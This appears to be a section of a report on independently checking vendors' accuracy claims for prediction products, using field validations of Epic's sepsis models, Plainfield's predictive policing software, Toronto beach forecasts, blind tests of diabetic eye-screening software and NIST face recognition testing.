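Vendors whose products are built on language models may replace the model before a live test ends. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Sol on 9 July 2026 and GPT-6-Astra eight weeks later. If a vendor switches to the new model, the earlier live results come from a product it no longer sells. The new model's training data may also include the outcomes that the old model had to predict.

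## Independent validation of products in use

A product in use has already made dated predictions, so testing it need not take years. Anyone with the stored predictions and the later outcomes can score them. Hospitals have both, and much of the best evidence on commercial prediction products comes from researchers who checked software that their own hospital had bought.

### Epic's sepsis model at one hospital

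Epic built its first sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. About every 15 minutes, the model uses a patient's electronic record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. By 2021 the model had 170 customers, which together ran hundreds of hospitals.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The AUROC there was 0.63. The hospital sent an alert when a score reached 6, which is within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggests. The published figures imply these results:

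| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of patients, caught 33% of the sepsis cases and had a specificity of 83%. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Its overall accuracy was 80%, while a product that never sends an alert would have been 93% accurate.

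Doctors were already treating most of the 843 patients the model flagged correctly. Treatment was late for only 183 of them, who had not received antibiotics by three hours after sepsis began. These 183 were about one in 38 of all the patients the model flagged.

### The dispute over what counts as sepsis

Epic rejected the findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first. It added that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that customers can see its formula and inputs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short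 among Michigan Medicine patients*.

The objection about the threshold applies to the number of alerts but not to the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Raising the threshold would have reduced false alarms but also lowered the sensitivity, which was already only 33%.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gave a different explanation in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used either public health surveillance criteria or diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs of inflammation and organ failure. He thought Epic's analysis measured how well the model predicts sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. He did not think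 the analysis was wrong, but that measure is of little use to a hospital worried about the cases clinicians miss.

Some evidence suggests that the definition matters this much. Cull and colleagues tested the same model in 2023 using diagnosis codes to identify sepsis and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Their patients also differed from Michigan's, so the definition may not explain the whole difference. Still, Epic's figure could be accurate but measure something few buyers would have asked about.

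### Predictions made before doctors act

A second Michigan team tested whether the model gave doctors any advance warning. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used 77,582 hospital stays, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They looked for four orders as signs that a clinician suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a laboratory test for microbes in the blood) and a lactate measurement (a blood test that can show organs are short of oxygen). In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

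Kamran and colleagues gave each patient the highest score the model had produced up to a chosen moment, then moved that moment earlier:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

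With the same model, patients and definition of sepsis, the AUROC ranged from very good to no better than guessing, depending only on which predictions were included. A vendor could truthfully report an AUROC of 0.87, but that figure includes scores calculated after the patient was already known to have sepsis.

Many press accounts give the last figure as 0.53 instead of 0.47. The 0.53 comes from a separate analysis that removed only predictions made after a blood culture order, while the 0.47 is based only on predictions made before any of the four orders. The University of Michigan's announcement, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), reports the 0.53 and describes it as the share of sepsis patients who got higher risk scores, but it is an AUROC.

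In separate analyses, the model's AUROC was 0.61 on predictions made before fluids, 0.55 before either treatment and 0.49 before either diagnostic test. Clinicians order a blood culture when they suspect a serious infection, and the model did worst when limited to information from before such orders. Its inputs also included antibiotics. Much of the time, then, its predictions reflected what doctors already suspected.

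The fault is counting predictions made too late to be an early warning. This differs from a leak of future data because the inputs were available to the model when it made those later predictions. Creatinine raised a similar problem in the kidney disease studies, where it was a reasonable input for one claimed purpose but revealed the answer for another.

Part of the fall to 0.47 also occurs because earlier predictions have less data to work with. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. The difference of about 0.06 is a rough estimate of what the orders had contributed, similar to the difference-in-differences method for language models. The true contribution could be larger, since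 nursing scores may also reflect a nurse's concern.

The AUROC below 0.5, which would normally mean that the model ranked patients slightly backwards, may be a side effect of using each patient's highest score. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours, while the median stay for patients without sepsis was 86 hours, so many of them had much longer to record a high score by chance. An auditor who repeats this test should compare patients over similar lengths of time.

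### Results at other hospitals and for other Epic models

Both of those studies took place at one hospital, in overlapping years. For a wider view, researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, collected 22 independent studies of Epic's prediction models, covering more than 2.3 million patients. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, compared the pooled results with Epic's documentation:

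| What the model predicts | Independent AUROC (95% interval) | Epic's AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, first version | 0.65 (0.61 to 0.70) | No single figure (0.76 to 0.83) |
| Death within a set period | 0.76 (0.67 to 0.83) | 0.89 (0.89 to 0.90) |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 (0.68 to 0.73) | 0.73 (0.73 to 0.74) |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 (0.54 to 0.68) | 0.77 (no interval) |
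| Deterioration on the ward | 0.79 (0.76 to 0.80) | 0.80 (0.75 to 0.84) |

Epic's intervals lie above the independent ones for the first three models, so Patel and colleagues conclude that these models underperformed. The evidence differs a lot from model to model.

For readmission, the two intervals nearly overlap, and the pooled figure includes 467 patients receiving intravenous antibiotics at home, for whom the AUROC was 0.51. The four US hospitals that tested the model on general admissions found AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.76, roughly consistent with Epic's 0.73. Two of the three studies of the mortality model covered only cancer patients, who are harder to rank because most are seriously ill. The third covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over and found an AUROC of 0.82, still well below 0.89.

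Epic's figures for two other models were about right. The deterioration index performed almost exactly as claimed. Epic reported a score of 0.90 for its model of the risk of death in intensive care, and the only independent study, on 63,775 patients, found 0.89. The accuracy of Epic's published figures therefore varied between models, even though the company used similar methods.

The pooled sepsis result is less reliable than one would expect from 922,754 hospital stays. It combines the two overlapping Michigan studies with one study of nine hospitals in a single network. Patel and colleagues used the 0.62 figure for the second Michigan study, and choosing 0.87 or 0.47 would have changed the result.

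In the nine-hospital study, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, even though the model and research team were the same throughout. The two lowest results came from the hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of stays, and the two highest from hospitals where it affected 4 to 5%. The correlation between the sepsis rate and the AUROC is about −0.8. Hospitals with more sepsis tend to have sicker patients, and septic patients are harder for a model to identify when many others are also very ill.

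Epic replied that most of the 22 studies tested first-generation models. A spokesperson told TechTarget that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients and that researchers had independently validated it at four health systems (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). Both statements are true, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original sepsis model in August 2025, compared with 95 using the new one.

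### The newer sepsis model

Epic released the second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each health system retrains it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters, using the scores it produced in live use. They set the alert threshold separately at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

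| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | AUROC before clinicians acted | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% |

These results are within or above Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86 at every site except Michigan, which was slightly below it. The model also passed the test that the first version had failed. Its AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Even so, at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

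The 60% sensitivity figure leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, with the highest share at Michigan. If those patients count as missed, Michigan's sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42%. Many of them may have arrived so ill that nobody needed a prediction, but a buyer should know that the figure excludes them.

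Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested its own retrained copy of the sepsis model without showing the scores to clinicians. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found an AUROC of 0.89 using Sepsis-3, the definition they had trained the model on. Sepsis-3 identifies sepsis from a suspected infection together with failing organs.

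They also repeated Kamran's timing test and report that removing predictions made after an order for a blood culture or antibiotics did not lower the AUROC. This is weak evidence for Sepsis-3, because they had already set onset at the first culture or antibiotic, so the test removed almost nothing. Removing predictions made after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Part of that drop may come from a change in the patients included, because a measure of precision rose at the same time, as it would if the remaining group had a higher rate of sepsis. The test by Wong, Currey and colleagues is more convincing because they timed onset by when patients met the full criteria, then moved it back to the first order.

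Because each hospital trains its own copy of the model, a good result at one is not direct evidence about another. All five health systems had retrained the model, and none of the results show how it performs without retraining.

### A sepsis model that kept its score

Sepsis Watch, developed at Duke University's health system, maintained its high performance at new hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments run by Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960.

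The same study reports a much lower area under the precision-recall curve, between 0.177 and 0.252. This measure is roughly the average positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing would score about the base rate, so 0.2 can be a real achievement for a rare condition. Still, on average across those levels, only about one in six to one in four flagged patients would have sepsis. A hospital that saw only the AUROC of 0.96 might expect far fewer false alarms.

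The test was external but not fully independent, because at least seven of the researchers had also worked on introducing the model at Duke. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes that work. Emergency departments are also a favourable setting, because many of their patients are plainly not septic.

### Separating the causes of a gap

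When a product scores lower in the field than in its brochure, the original test may have leaked, the patients may differ or the outcome may have another definition. The size of the gap can't show which, because each of these can produce a large one. Dutta and colleagues, and Wong, Currey and colleagues, changed one thing at a time with the newer Epic model:

| What changed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Sepsis definition: a surveillance definition, Sepsis-3 or the one for hospital quality reports | 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 |
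| Patients: everyone, or only those admitted from the emergency department | 0.89 or 0.75 |
| Location at the time of each prediction: emergency department, ward or intensive care | 0.90, 0.82 or 0.76 |
| Unit scored at Emory: each patient's highest score, or every prediction during the stay | 0.90 or 0.76 |

With the same model, three of these changes moved the AUROC by 0.14, about the gap between Epic's claim and the first Michigan result. In the Boston data, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. These patients are easy to rank below patients with sepsis, so including them raises the AUROC. The early Michigan studies covered only hospital stays, so their AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.63 are not directly comparable with the newer results.

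The last row reflects a choice that brochures rarely explain, whether to evaluate the model once per patient or on every prediction. A model that updates every 15 minutes may produce hundreds of predictions for one patient. Evaluating once per patient gives the model credit if any prediction before onset was high enough, even if many others were low. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many researchers report only this patient-level result. Nurses and doctors, however, experience the model's performance prediction by prediction. At the four health systems, staff would have had to respond to between 21 and 35 alerts from the newer model to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours.

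An auditor can work through the possible causes in the same way. They can rescore the stored predictions with the vendor's outcome definition to see how much of the gap comes from the definition, and compare results within similar groups of patients, such as ward patients aged over 65, to see how much comes from the mix of patients. To test for inputs that give the answer away, they can count only predictions made before an earlier cutoff. Those predictions also use less data, and a simple comparison model helps to separate the two effects.

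These steps cannot detect test-set reuse or duplicated patients in the vendor's original test, since the evidence is in the vendor's files. An auditor can usefully run the finished model on new patients from the hospitals where the vendor developed it. The population and the definition stay nearly the same, so a large fall in accuracy suggests either a faulty original test or a change over time. Using patients from the original period whom the developers never used would also rule out a change over time, but only the vendor or its partner hospitals can supply their data.

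Patel and colleagues list overfitting, different populations, changes over time and different alert thresholds as possible reasons for Epic's gaps, but thresholds can't explain them because the comparison used AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. For the first sepsis model, the published evidence supports at least three causes: a definition built on billing codes, large differences between hospitals, and inputs that followed doctors' decisions. The evidence isn't enough to determine precisely how much each contributed.

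### When alerts change the outcome

Once people act on a product's predictions, their actions affect the outcomes used to score it. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. If early treatment prevents sepsis in 20 of those 40, the records will show 20 correct alerts instead of 40, so the model appears less accurate the more its alerts help.

Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has a suspected infection if a clinician orders a culture and gives antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both for someone whose organs are failing for another reason, and that patient will then be recorded as a sepsis case. If this happened in 10 of the 60 false alarms, the model would appear to be right 50 times instead of 40.

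Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They point out that sepsis rates stayed the same after the new model went live, and that all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old one. This is reassuring, but alerts could still change which patients get the label without changing the total. The problem also affects their comparison of the two versions, in which the new model did better at every site. Only the new model was sending alerts while the old one ran in the background, so any labels created by alerts would have favoured the new one. The Boston study avoided this problem by running as a silent trial, in which clinicians never saw the scores, and its result of 0.89 suggests that the effect was not large.

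Even a correct accuracy figure doesn't show that patients benefit. In 2021 Epic cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked its system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Cull and colleagues found 44% lower odds of death after their hospital introduced alerts. Dutta and colleagues warn that this before-and-after comparison relied on billing codes. If alerts lead staff to diagnose milder cases, the death rate among diagnosed patients will fall even if nobody's treatment improves. Another evaluation, cited by Kamran and colleagues, found that patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when their hospital used the model.

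### Crime predictions in Plainfield

Predictive policing has the same difficulty, because a patrol sent to a predicted crime may prevent it. Geolitica, formerly PredPol, sold software that used past crime reports to predict where and when crimes were most likely. It told customers that patrolling the predicted places would deter crime. If officers patrol a predicted place and no crime occurs, either the prediction was wrong or the patrol deterred the crime.

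The police in Plainfield, New Jersey, bought Geolitica's software but ignored its predictions, which allowed an unusually clean test of them. The contract listed $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for a second. Reporters at The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, found the predictions on an unsecured server and obtained crime reports and patrol records from the department. Officers had visited only 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, and officials said those visits were coincidences.

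The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains the method. The reporters removed the 129 visited locations and counted a prediction as correct if police later recorded a crime of the predicted type, in the predicted place and during the predicted shift of just over 11 hours. They were generous about place, using boxes 600 feet across where Geolitica claimed 500. The results for February to December 2018 were:

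| Type of crime | Predictions | Crimes reported | Crimes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 139 | 20 |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 116 | 8 |
| All predicted types | 23,631 | 336 | 34 |

Fewer than 100 of Geolitica's 23,631 predictions were correct, a success rate below 0.5%. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) leads with a version of this figure, which makes the software look worse than the evidence warrants because Geolitica issued 80 predictions a day in a city with about one relevant crime a day. Even if the software had predicted all 336 crimes, with one correct prediction for each, its success rate would have been only 1.4%. The share of crimes it predicted, 10%, is more informative.

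The reporters concluded that the software did slightly better than choosing locations at random. A rough calculation suggests that it did better than that for some crimes. On average, about nine boxes for robbery or assault were active at any moment, covering around 2% of Plainfield's six square miles. Geolitica's boxes contained 20 of the 139 crimes, compared with about three expected for boxes placed at random. For burglary, Geolitica's boxes contained eight crimes, compared with about four expected at random.

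Random placement is too easy a baseline because crime clusters. The Markup cites a Seattle study in which half of all reported incidents occurred on 4.5% of the city's blocks. A police department that marked the previous year's highest-crime blocks on a map might have matched the software without paying for it. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, another customer, wrote that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience. A fair test would compare the software with a list of past hot spots covering the same area.

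If police hear about only two in five violent crimes, as one national survey found, the true success rate might be two or three times higher, but still under 2%. Geolitica did not respond to the findings, and it planned to close at the end of 2023. Its website had carried a testimonial from a Plainfield sergeant who said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the predicted boxes and described a robbery that took place ten feet from one. The patrol records contradict his statement about the training, but the robbery could well have happened as he described, since a product that makes 80 predictions a day will sometimes be close.

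### Beach forecasts in Toronto

The evidence on Toronto's beach forecasts is thinner and comes mainly from press reports. The city takes daily water samples at supervised beaches in summer and tests them for the bacterium *E. coli*, according to its page *About Beach Water Quality*. The results take about a day, so warning signs are based on the previous day's water. In June 2022, officials began using forecasts from Cann Forecast, a Montreal company, to decide when to open two of the city's most frequently contaminated beaches. Reports collected in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, describe days when the model predicted that the water was safe even though the water's appearance or past experience suggested otherwise.

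The developer claimed more than 90% accuracy, according to one report in the database. An article from WWF-Canada instead describes the developer's model as 90% *more* accurate. That is a comparison with some other method, and it could be true of a model that is often wrong. An auditor would have to find out which claim the developer was making before testing either.

A local resident named Fleisher kept a spreadsheet comparing the forecasts with the laboratory results and found that the forecasts were right less than half the time, according to a Toronto Star report in the same database. The health department defended letting the forecast overrule a bad test, arguing that conditions could have improved since the sample was taken. That is a reasonable argument for having a forecast, but it doesn't show that this one was accurate. To check accuracy, Tuesday's forecast should be compared with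 the sample taken on Tuesday, even though the result arrives on Wednesday. If Fleisher compared each forecast with the previous day's sample, some of the disagreements would reflect real changes in the water rather than forecast errors.

The choice of beaches could also explain much of the gap. At a beach that is clean nine days in ten, a model that always answers "safe" is 90% accurate. Toronto used its forecasts at two beaches with frequent contamination, where always answering "safe" would often be wrong and put swimmers at risk. A high accuracy figure can be weak evidence that a model predicts well. For one Ontario beach model, Windsor-Essex County Health Unit's *2025 Predictive Modeling Program Evaluation Auxiliary Report* (2026) reports 93% agreement between predictions and measurements, but a correlation of only 0.46 between predicted and measured *E. coli* levels.

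## Blind comparisons of competing products

Most of the field studies above tested one product at a time, using different patients and often different definitions of the outcome, so comparing scores across studies is a poor way to choose between products. In a blind comparison, an independent body collects the cases and withholds the correct answers from vendors, who submit finished software. The testers then run every product on every case and score the results by the same rules.

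Entrants in most prediction contests can see the test cases but not the answers. When the testers run the software themselves, vendors see neither, so they can't train on the test cases, label them by hand or leave out the hard ones. If vendors have agreed in advance to publication, they also can't withhold a poor result.

Some of the largest tests of this kind cover software for diabetic eye screening. Diabetes can cause diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms. England's National Health Service therefore photographs the eyes of people with diabetes every year or two, and up to three trained graders review the photographs from each visit. Software could do the first reading and send human graders only the visits that might show disease.

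### The London test

Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues (2024), in *Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images*, describe how researchers tested such software at a screening programme in north-east London:

1. They looked for products with the European certificate required for this kind of medical software. They invited 22 vendors in May 2022, and three more eligible vendors came forward later, making 25.
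2. They sent participating vendors 6,268 photographs from 1,000 old screening visits, without the grades, to check that the software could read the programme's files. None of these patients appeared in the main test.
3. Each vendor packaged its software to run offline on a hospital server. The researchers compared its output on the sample photographs with what the vendor got on its own machines, and the vendor fixed any problems until the two matched.
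4. The researchers then ran each product on 202,886 consecutive visits from 2021 and 2022, about 1.2 million images. They kept the human grades in a separate place, out of the vendors' reach.

Eight vendors took part. Getting one product installed and checked took between 96 and 460 days.

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) names each product in its results. The correct answer for each visit was the final human grade for the worse eye. Of the 201,438 visits with complete grades, 24,479 had "referable" disease, meaning retinopathy beyond the mild stage or signs of damage near the centre of the retina. A visit counted as flagged if the product reported any retinopathy, could not assess the images or failed to process them.

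| Product | Sensitivity for referable disease | False positives among people with no retinopathy | Share of all visits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 61.4% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt (Eyenuk) | 98.2% | 26.4% | 48.5% |
| EyeCheckup AI | 95.8% | 50.6% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 13.2% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi (Artelus) | 87.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 8.6% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 4.3% | 22.8% |
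| Retmarker | 83.7% | 18.2% | 32.7% |

NEC's sensitivity was half a percentage point higher than EyeArt's, so a buyer who saw only the sensitivity column would probably choose NEC. The difference amounts to about 110 more cases of referable disease over the two years. But NEC also flagged about 50,000 more visits, so human graders would have had to read roughly 450 extra visits for each extra case. Sensitivity doesn't reflect this extra work, since a program that flagged everyone would have a sensitivity of 100% and save no work.

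Some of the spread reflects where vendors set their thresholds. Six of the eight products had a second approved threshold that flagged fewer people. But at the settings tested, some products caught less referable disease than others and also raised more false alarms. EyeArt did better on both measures than EyeCheckup AI and DRISTi, and Remidio did better on both than Retmarker.

The test confirmed that the products detected the most dangerous disease well. Every product flagged at least 95.8% of the 1,978 visits with proliferative retinopathy, the stage at which fragile new blood vessels can bleed and destroy sight, and at least 96.7% of the 3,881 visits at the stage before that. Overall sensitivity varied more because 76% of the referable cases were mild retinopathy with signs of damage near the centre of the retina, and products flagged between 79.5% and 98.3% of those.

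### Objections to the London results

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight products did as well as or better than the human first graders on the two severe stages, but this depends on what counts as a detection. The first graders called 95.8% of the proliferative cases referable, but they reported at least some retinopathy in 98.4% of them. The products got credit for reporting any retinopathy, so 98.4% is the fairer comparison, and only NEC, EyeArt and DRISTi beat it. At the stage before proliferative disease, the equivalent human figure was 99.4%. Only NEC and EyeArt beat the human graders at both stages.

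The answer key also favours the human graders. A second person checks only 10% of the visits in which the first grader sees no retinopathy. If the first grader misses retinopathy that a product detects, the detection usually counts as a false positive. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite evidence that human graders miss 11% of mild cases. At that rate, about 4,900 of the 131,669 visits recorded as free of retinopathy would have had mild disease. MONA flags 44% of mild cases, so these errors might explain 1.6 percentage points of its 4.3% false positive rate. For NEC, they would explain less than four points of its 61.4% rate.

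An external review for the UK National Screening Committee, *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), found that only EyeArt, NEC and EyeCheckup AI matched human graders' sensitivity for referable disease, and that all three had lower specificity than the humans. Rudnicka and colleagues say the products could cut human grading by 26 to 77%, but the 77% figure is for MONA, which missed about one referable case in six. A buyer who wants human-level sensitivity can expect to cut grading by about half at most.

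Few of the missed cases in the London paper were urgent, which partly answers the concern about them. Among 18,887 visits with referable disease and good eyesight, each product missed between five and 24 patients whom the service later referred urgently to an eye department.

The reviewers thought the evidence was good enough for a trial inside the screening service. But they found little evidence on how the people who do the second grading behave when software sends them many more patients, and no recent UK study of costs. The committee still did not recommend automated grading when it opened a public consultation in May 2026, according to *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence in the diabetic eye* (2026).

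### The US test and its masked products

In an earlier study, *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study...*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) tested seven products from five companies on 311,604 photographs of 23,724 US veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. Each company sent a computer loaded with a locked copy of its software, which the researchers ran without an internet connection and later erased. To encourage companies to take part, the researchers agreed to identify the products only as A to G.

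Sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and specificity from 60.4% to 83.7% against the original human grades. These scores look much worse than London's, but the task was different because the veterans' health system refers patients with even mild retinopathy, and Lee and colleagues also counted unreadable photographs as cases to refer.

Experts then regraded a subset of 735 visits without seeing the original grades. In this subset, product A missed 25.6% of the proliferative cases, while the original human graders missed none. All seven products had regulatory approval or were already in clinical use somewhere, but a clinic that owned one of them could not find out whether it was product A.

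Only Product G was not significantly worse than the human graders on either sensitivity or specificity. Within weeks, Eyenuk (2021) announced in a commentary that G was its product EyeArt. Masking the products therefore allowed the selective publicity that blind tests should prevent, because a vendor with a good result can name itself while the others stay hidden.

Eyenuk also objected that the scoring grouped unreadable photographs with disease. When it separated the two, EyeArt's sensitivity on the regraded visits rose from 80.5% to 99.4%, so nearly all its apparent misses must have been photographs that the experts could not read but the software passed as clear. The higher figure measures how well EyeArt finds disease in usable photographs, but the lower one also matters because a patient whose unreadable photograph is passed as clear would go home without anyone having seen the retina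 properly.

Which product came first in London also depends on how unreadable photographs are treated. If visits that humans could not grade count as cases to refer, NEC's sensitivity falls from 98.7% to 95.9%, while EyeArt's falls only from 98.2% to 97.8%.

Eyenuk's other complaint was that human graders are an imperfect standard, and that a specialist reading centre should have supplied the answers. Lee and colleagues had already argued in their paper that regulators accept expert human grading, and that their experts worked independently, with another specialist settling disagreements. Eyenuk also said that products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after a clinical trial need no further testing. The differences between Seattle and Atlanta give reason to doubt this. Atlanta routinely widened patients' pupils with drops and retook poor photographs, and human graders found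 the photographs from 2.5% of its visits unreadable, compared with 16.2% in Seattle. The products generally did better in Atlanta.

### The Tanzanian test

Three of the London vendors later took part in a smaller test in Tanzania, led by Charles Cleland and summarised in the International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026). The researchers ran four named products on 2,068 photographs of 689 people, 379 of whom had referable disease. English screening graders supplied the reference grades. The fourth product, SELENA+, had a sensitivity of 91.8% and a specificity of 72.9%.

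For the other three, the table compares the Tanzanian results with London's. The London sensitivities include visits that humans could not grade, because the main Tanzanian figures also include unreadable photographs.

| Product | Sensitivity, London | Sensitivity, Tanzania | Specificity, London | Specificity, Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OphtAI | 83.5% | 83.9% | 74.5% | 79.0% |
| Remidio | 80.3% | 93.7% | 80.9% | 70.3% |
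| MONA | 75.2% | 89.5% | 86.5% | 76.8% |

OphtAI was the most sensitive of the three in London and the least sensitive in Tanzania. The ten-point gap between it and Remidio in Tanzania is too large for chance to explain, even with only 379 cases. Differences in severity could explain part of the change, since severe disease is easier to spot and about a quarter of the referable cases in Tanzania were proliferative, against 8% in London, but that should have helped OphtAI too. Remidio and MONA both gained sensitivity and lost specificity, as they would if the vendors had supplied versions with lower thresholds. A hospital in Kilimanjaro that prioritized sensitivity and relied on the London ranking would have chosen the least sensitive product for its patients.

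The share of alerts that are correct also depends on the base rate. Remidio's specificity was lower in Tanzania than in London, yet about 79% of its alerts in Tanzania were correct, compared with 39% in London, because 55% of the Tanzanian patients had referable disease.

All the products again did well on proliferative retinopathy. Three found all 93 cases and SELENA+ missed one. A perfect score on 93 cases is still compatible with a true sensitivity of 96%, which is why the London team wanted about 200,000 visits. They calculated that they needed that many to get 300 to 600 proliferative cases in each of the three main ethnic groups.

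The two tests also provide a check on results from single-product studies. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Real-Life Advantages of the MONA.health Artificial Intelligence Software* reports that MONA had 100% sensitivity and 99.81% specificity for referable disease. One experienced nurse took every photograph in that study, so the images were probably better than in routine screening. The figures may be correct for those patients, but neither blind test produced results close to them. In London, MONA had a sensitivity of 84.2% and a specificity of 86.5%, even with unreadable photographs left out.

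### Continuing tests of face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, tests face recognition software on an ongoing basis, whereas the eye tests were single events. Developers send in compiled programs, and NIST runs them on photographs the developers never see and publishes the error rates under each developer's name. Developers can submit a new version only once every few months, so they get few chances to tune a program to the hidden photographs.

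These tests have confirmed some very high accuracy figures. NIST reported in 2018 that the best program failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches through good-quality photographs of 12 million people. Vendors often advertise their NIST rankings, which are much better evidence than the vendors' own tests, but each ranking applies only to one version of the software, one task and one kind of photograph. Error rates are much higher on poor images, such as those from a badly placed camera.

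NIST also tests programs that estimate a person's age from a photograph. In its 2024 results, the lowest average error on visa photographs was about 3.1 years. A vendor could fairly advertise that as "accurate to about three years", but if the errors follow a bell curve, about one estimate in five would be off by more than five years. Errors that large matter to a shop that uses the software to refuse alcohol to teenagers.

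### The vendors who stay out

In the London test, 17 of the 25 vendors did not take part. In the US, 18 of 23 companies did not participate, and the Tanzanian researchers ended up with four of the 26 systems they had identified, partly because some developers declined or never replied. If vendors with weak products are more likely to refuse, the published results will make the products on the market look better than they are.

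Fajtl and colleagues report that one reason vendors gave for withdrawing was a lack of confidence that their software would do well on London's photographs. Some vendors also said they could not meet the deadline, and one said it could not make its product run offline. The maker of SELENA+ was invited to join the London comparison and did not take part, but its product did well in Tanzania, so a buyer can't assume that an absent product is a bad one.

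England requires its human graders to catch more than 85% of referable disease, and six of the eight products tested in London did so. The vendors of the other 17 products did not take part, so the share of all 25 that meet the standard could be anywhere from 24% to 92%.

Hiding vendors' names does not seem to attract many more of them. The masked US test attracted 22% of the companies invited and the open London test 32%, although the two took place in different countries and years. In *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025) argue that testers should accept only vendors who agree to be named in the published results, and should publish the list of everyone they invited. Several of them worked on the London test, which followed both rules. A buyer can use that list to ask a vendor why it did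 not take part.

### Repeat rounds and new versions

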